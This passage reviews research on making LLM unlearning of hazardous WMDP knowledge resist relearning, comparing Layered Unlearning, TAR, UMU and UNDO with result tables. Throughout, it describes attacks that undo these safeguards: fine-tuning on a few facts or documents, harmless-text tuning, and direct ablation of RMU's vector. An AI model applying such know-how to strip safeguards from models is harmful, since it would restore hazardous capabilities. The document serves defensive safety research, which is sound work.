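Deeb and Roger found that training an RMU model on some of the unlearned facts brings back others. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, suggest that this happens because ordinary unlearning creates a single block for all the forgotten text. Their remedy, Layered Unlearning, builds several blocks that cover different parts of that text.

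The method splits the forget set at random into k parts called folds, F₁ to F_k. It then runs an ordinary unlearning method such as RMU k times. Stage i uses

forget set = F₁ ∪ … ∪ Fᵢ

retain set = R ∪ Fᵢ₊₁ ∪ … ∪ F_k

where R is the usual retain text. With two folds, A and B, the first stage makes the model forget A but keep B. A detector that fires on all hazardous text would fail at this, so training has to produce one that is specific to A. The second stage makes the model forget both folds, which adds a block that covers B and possibly A as well.

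Retraining the model on B disables the second block but is much less likely to change the first, which never interfered with B. Retraining on A has to disable both blocks, and if the second one covers both folds, B comes back too. So we should expect A to stay forgotten after retraining on B, but not the reverse.

Qian and colleagues tested this on Zephyr with a 735-question version of WMDP. They retrained each model on either the multiple-choice questions from one fold or text on the same material, then tested it on the other fold.

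| Test | RMU (%) | Layered RMU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fold A, before retraining | 26 | 21 |
| Fold A, after retraining on B's questions | 45 | 30 |
| Fold A, after retraining on B's text | 51 | 41 |
| Fold B, before retraining | 29 | 28 |
| Fold B, after retraining on A's questions | 45 | 43 |
| Fold B, after retraining on A's text | 48 | 53 |

Retraining on B restores much less of A in the layered model than in plain RMU, but retraining on A restores B about equally well in both. Each fold has about 367 questions, so the 15-point gap after training on B's questions is roughly four standard errors. The layered model's five-point disadvantage in the last row could be chance.

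Training on text is a stronger attack than training on questions. Qian and colleagues compare how much accuracy the layered model and plain RMU regain on fold A, treating any starting score below 25% as 25%. The layered model regains about a quarter as much as plain RMU after training on fold B's questions, and about two thirds as much after training on fold B's text.

Adding folds doesn't reliably help. With four folds, retraining on the text of the last fold raised the score on the first to 33%, but retraining on the text of the second raised it to 51%. Plain RMU reached 47% in both cases. The method also has to distinguish every pair of folds, and the number of pairs, k(k−1)/2 for k folds, grows quickly. Qian and colleagues say that each stage needs careful tuning.

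They also checked whether the benefit comes just from using a different random vector for each fold. Without the stages, separate vectors gave little protection, and fold A still rose to 53% after training on B's text. This control may be weaker than it looks, because if they drew the vectors as RMU's code does, the vectors would have pointed in largely the same direction.

The explanation in terms of several blocks is plausible, but for Zephyr the evidence is the pattern of scores. In a tiny model with attention and no MLPs, Qian and colleagues swapped parts between layered and ordinary unlearned versions and found that the resistance came from the attention weights. That can't fully explain resistance in RMU, because its released code changes only MLP weights.

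The cost to general ability is small. Zephyr's MMLU score is 57% after either version of RMU, compared with 58% originally.

The practical benefit is less certain, because the protection depends on the attacker having no text from the first fold. If the folds are chosen at random, someone who collects papers on the subject will probably find material from all of them. A developer might do better to fill the first fold with the material outsiders are least likely to have. Qian and colleagues also didn't test fine-tuning on harmless text. Fine-tuning on ordinary web pages restored nearly everything in plain RMU models, and it might weaken all the layers at once.

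### Rehearsing the attack

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduces Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which, unlike Layered Unlearning, includes fine-tuning attacks in its training. TAR first installs an ordinary safeguard and then trains the model to withstand simulated attacks on it.

For hazardous knowledge, the first safeguard is Random Mapping, a relative of RMU. For each token t of a hazardous text, it minimizes

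1 − |cos(h(t), r(t))|

at every layer, where h(t) is the activation and r(t) is a fixed Gaussian vector that depends only on which token it is. "Virus" always gets one vector and "from" gets another. An ordinary prediction loss on harmless text protects the model's other abilities.

RMU uses one target for a whole subject, while Random Mapping gives each token t in the vocabulary its own target, r(t). Nearly all of these targets are almost at right angles to one another, so there is no single direction for ablation to remove. The loss also doesn't depend on the activation's length, and it is the same whether the activation points along r(t) or −r(t).

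A model that met these targets exactly would keep more information than one that met RMU's, because each activation would still identify its token. The activations would contain nothing about the surrounding text, so the model could no longer work out what a sentence meant, but anyone with the list of vectors could use them to recover the sentence.

In the second phase, TAR repeats these steps 750 times:

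1. Fine-tune a copy of the model for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At several points along the way, measure how uncertain the copy is about the next token in hazardous text.
3. Change the original model's weights in a direction that should make the attacked copy more uncertain, while keeping the original's predictions and activations on harmless text steady.

Tracing exactly how the original weights affect the end of a 64-step attack would take far too much computation. TAR instead computes the gradient at the copy's weights and applies it to the original weights, as if the attack had shifted them by a constant amount.

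Entropy, −Σ p·log p, measures the model's uncertainty and is highest when the model gives every token the same probability. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to raise the attacked copy's prediction error instead. The error jumped in the first few steps of the attack and then fell again, so a slightly longer attack would have succeeded. When they raised entropy, the defense eventually held throughout the simulated attack.

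They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct against 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. These are the biology results, with recovered shares calculated from the scores. General ability is the MMLU score excluding biology-related subjects.

| Model | General ability (%) | Biology before attacks (%) | Biology after attacks, average (%) | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 | – |
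| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 | 86% |
| Random Mapping alone | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 79% |
| Simulated attacks alone | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 | Below zero |
| TAR with less weight on attacks | 62.5 | 29.3 | 39.9 | 26% |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 17% |

Most of the resistance in Tamirisa and colleagues' TAR method comes from the simulated attacks. With Random Mapping alone, a model regains almost as much of the forgotten knowledge after fine-tuning as it does with RMU, even though Random Mapping gives each token its own target and works at every layer. RMU's weakness under fine-tuning therefore can't come mainly from using a single vector.

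TAR lowers general ability by 12.6 points, compared with 1.5 for RMU. Putting less weight on the simulated attacks reduces the loss to 4.8 points and still limits the recovered share to 26%, which seems a better trade-off. In cybersecurity, TAR lowers general ability by 7.5 points and limits the recovered share to 22%, compared with 75% for RMU.

The fourth row suggests that TAR works by making the model get worse at answering hazardous questions when it is trained on hazardous text. Without Random Mapping, the model starts at 47.3% in biology, and the attacks lower its score to 35.5%. In one 1,000-step attack on the full TAR model, the prediction error never fell below 7 per token, which is a perplexity of about 1,100. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that when TAR keeps the hazardous score low after an attack, the model's general ability is low too.

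They consider this acceptable, since an attacker who wants a working model has to preserve its abilities. That is a fair position for a defender. But a low score from a model that breaks under training doesn't show that knowledge was erased, any more than a low score after gradient ascent does. Honest users' models could also collapse if their training data happened to contain hazardous text. Fine-tuning on clean data seems safe. Training on economics raised the biology-protected model's economics score by 5.0 points and its hazardous biology score by only 2.0.

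### How TAR held up in later tests

TAR depends on its developer anticipating the right attacks. When Tamirisa and colleagues left one type of attack out of the training, that type raised the biology score to 58.7%, compared with 29.7% when they included it. They also found that protection was uneven against adapters and some unfamiliar learning rates.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, published a few months after TAR, found that the outcome of 1,000-step attacks varied with the order of the attacker's training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this and traced it to a software fault that had limited their tests to orderings already used in TAR's training. With the fault corrected, the defense held for 500 steps in repeated runs but became erratic after that.

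The right input could also get past the safeguard without any fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues found that training data they had intended as harmless contained a lot of hazardous material, and the weakness disappeared when they cleaned the data and trained new models.

The poor fluency of Che and colleagues' TAR model is consistent with the large loss of general ability shown in the table. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested TAR and SEAM, a defense meant to make harmful fine-tuning backfire, and found both vulnerable to simple attacks.

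### Resisting relearning without resisting learning

A model can do well on relearning tests simply because it now learns little of anything. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, designed Update-Matched Unlearning (UMU) to avoid this problem. UMU is a second stage that developers can apply after RMU.

Like TAR, it rehearses attacks. In each round, a temporary adapter relearns the forgotten answers on a copy of the model for 20 steps, and UMU records how the weights have changed after 5, 10 and 20. It then adds each recorded change, Δ, to two models: the one it is defending, θ, and a frozen copy of the original RMU model, θ₀. It trains a second adapter, which belongs to θ, to minimize

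forget loss(θ + Δ) + KL(θ₀ + Δ ‖ θ + Δ)

The forget loss is the same as RMU's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far apart the two models' predictions are on retain text. Finally, the developer merges the second adapter into the weights and discards everything else.

The new idea is to add Δ to the frozen model as well. For each token, the gradient of the KL term with respect to the defended model's logits is p − q, where p is that model's predicted probabilities and q is the frozen model's. At the start of training θ equals θ₀, so if both models have received Δ, p equals q and the gradient is zero. If only the defended model has received Δ, the term trains it to return to its predictions before the update, and so to undo whatever it has just learned, including things unrelated to the forgotten facts.

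Li, Tao and colleagues checked this with Gradient Difference, a method that raises prediction error on forget text and lowers it on retain text. They fine-tuned each defended model to classify news stories. Accuracy reached 85.2% when the frozen model had received Δ and 78.9% when it hadn't, compared with 82.0% without a defense. The two defended models resisted relearning about equally well, so a relearning test alone would not have shown this difference.

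Their main experiments use two sets of facts. TOFU contains invented authors, whom the researchers teach the model about before unlearning, and FaithUn contains real people. A TOFU score is roughly the share of the correct answer's words that the model reproduces in order. FaithUn is multiple choice. These are the results for RMU on Llama-3.2-3B, apparently with attackers training adapters:

| Measure (%) | TOFU, RMU | TOFU, RMU + UMU | FaithUn, RMU | FaithUn, RMU + UMU |
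|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten facts, before retraining | 14.0 | 13.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| After retraining on 10% of them | 88.0 | 52.3 | 52.6 | 15.8 |
| After retraining on 30% of them | 91.0 | 58.2 | 75.5 | 24.6 |
| After harmless instruction tuning | 20.3 | 15.4 | 14.3 | 5.3 |
| Retained facts | 93.7 | 93.6 | 77.8 | 87.5 |
| General ability | 91.7 | 91.4 | 56.3 | 56.7 |
| News classification after training | 79.7 | 84.0 | 78.1 | 83.2 |

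The scores after retraining are for facts that the attacker did not train on. Ten percent of the TOFU forget set is at most four questions, yet retraining the RMU model on them brings back nearly everything it had forgotten. UMU cuts the gain from 74 points to 39, which still leaves about half of the recovery. On FaithUn, UMU prevents a larger share of the recovery.

The harmless-tuning results are much less informative. Answers matched at random to the wrong TOFU questions score 19.7%, so the RMU model's 20.3% after harmless tuning isn't evidence of recovered knowledge, and UMU had nothing to prevent. The FaithUn figures are also below the 33% that the researchers use as their threshold for forgetting, which is presumably what guessing among three options would score. (A score of exactly zero is odd on a multiple-choice test. It might mean that they counted only questions the unlearned model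 got wrong.)

WMDP is a better test of harmless tuning, since training on ordinary text has restored so much hazardous knowledge there. Li, Tao and colleagues report that UMU reduced the recovery of this knowledge after both harmful and harmless training and improved news classification, with slight losses in retained knowledge and general ability. They plot these results without giving exact scores.

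They also attacked the TOFU models by training all the weights. UMU's rehearsal used only adapters, but it still reduced recovery whether the attack trained adapters or all the weights. As with adapters, retraining on more of the forgotten facts recovered more of the others.

RMU remains a poor starting point in these tests. After retraining on 10% of the TOFU facts, RMU with UMU scores 52.3%, while Gradient Difference scores 45.4% and NPO only 18.2%, both without a second stage. A developer who cared mainly about resisting relearning would gain more here by replacing RMU than by adding UMU to it. However, NPO lowers the retained-facts score to 87.3%.

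UMU also keeps RMU's forget loss, which still favors adding a fixed vector. A model that resists fine-tuning may therefore still be vulnerable to someone who removes that vector directly. ILU, another method for making unlearning survive later fine-tuning, adds a penalty based on several fine-tuning tasks, but ablation still worked on the ILU-RMU version of Llama. Running the same test on a UMU model would show whether simulating attacks during training changes how the forgetting works or only makes it harder to undo by fine-tuning.

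### Copying outputs into fresh weights

TAR and UMU both keep the weights that learned the hazardous material and train them to suppress it in a way that is harder to undo. Lee and colleagues argue that this kind of training is the problem, and they demonstrate it with a best-case scenario for unlearning.

They trained one small model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's predictions on both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean almost perfectly. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, it learned the language much faster than the English-only model did.

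A third model, which started from random weights, went through the same matching. It gave the same outputs as the other two, but it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The difference in learning speed must therefore lie in the weights. A model can still have the forbidden knowledge even if its outputs match those of a model that never saw the forbidden text, which would seem to meet the field's gold standard.

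In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher model's output probabilities. If the teacher has unlearned a subject, its outputs convey little about that subject, and a student that starts with random weights has no other source for it. The training text can include hazardous passages, because the student learns to match the teacher's scrambled predictions for them rather than the words that come next.

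How well this works depends on how completely the teacher hides the knowledge, because any correct answers that remain in its outputs also reach the student. In an arithmetic experiment, RMU produced a rather poor teacher. The RMU model still got 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems right and kept only 62% accuracy on the addition and subtraction it was supposed to retain. With MaxEnt, which trains a model to give every token equal probability on forget text, the figures were 1.3% on multiplication and division and 80% on addition and subtraction. Distillation still made the RMU model considerably more resistant to relearning, but it worked better with MaxEnt.

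### Starting from partly damaged weights

Training a student from scratch is expensive. Lee and colleagues' cheaper version, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ_start = (1 − α)·θ_unlearned + α·β·N

where N is random noise, β sets its size, and α runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (no trace of the old weights). Distillation then repairs the copy until it has regained at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

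More damage gives more resistance but requires more repair. In the language experiment, resistance rose roughly in line with computation, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. In the arithmetic experiment, α had to reach about 0.55 to help meaningfully. The size of the noise mattered much less than α.

Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on WMDP, using a Gemma-2-2B model that they had unlearned with RMU or MaxEnt. It improved resistance to relearning in both biology and cybersecurity across seven kinds of attack. But MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average, and other methods had a similar tradeoff between resistance and general ability. The researchers suspect the cause was too little repair, since they distilled on text amounting to only 0.015% of the model's original training data.

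This experiment used α = 0.25 and β = 0, so the "noise" step added no noise and only multiplied every weight by 0.75. Multiplying by 4/3 would restore the weights exactly, so shrinking them did not by itself destroy any knowledge. Any erasure had to happen during the repair, when training could rebuild the useful abilities in a different way. With so little repair, much of the old structure may have survived.

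### Models that never learned the material

A model pretrained without the hazardous text gives the clearest yardstick for deep absence, because it has nothing to uncover. Lee and colleagues use such models to put UNDO's resistance on a scale:

resistance = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) ÷ (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

where P is each model's performance on the forgotten material after relearning. Zero means that UNDO resists no better than ordinary unlearning, and one means that it resists as well as the filtered model. At its strongest setting, UNDO reached the filtered model's level with 60–80% of the computation needed to retrain from scratch. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires someone to check all of it.

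Lee and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered model for up to 500 steps on the material it lacked, and it improved, though much more slowly than models that had learned the material and then unlearned it. To restore what filtering removed, an attacker has to supply the knowledge and pay for the training. This gives some protection against a person with a few documents, but little against someone with a large collection.

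These models were unusually easy to filter for, because Korean is easy to tell from English and the researchers could leave it out completely. Hazardous biology shares vocabulary, methods and many facts with ordinary biology, so a real filter would miss some hazardous documents and discard some harmless ones. A filtered model that knew ordinary biology well would also have less left to learn, so the gap between it and an unlearned model might be smaller.

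Lee and colleagues had no filtered version of Gemma to compare with in the WMDP experiment. To make a direct comparison for RMU, researchers could take two models that differ only in whether their pretraining data included the hazardous papers, and apply RMU to the one trained on them. They could then fine-tune both models on the five abstracts that restored most of the lost biology accuracy in Łucki and colleagues' test. The filtered model's gain would show how much the five abstracts can teach, including any improvement in test-taking. Any additional gain in the RMU model would come from knowledge that RMU had left in the weights.
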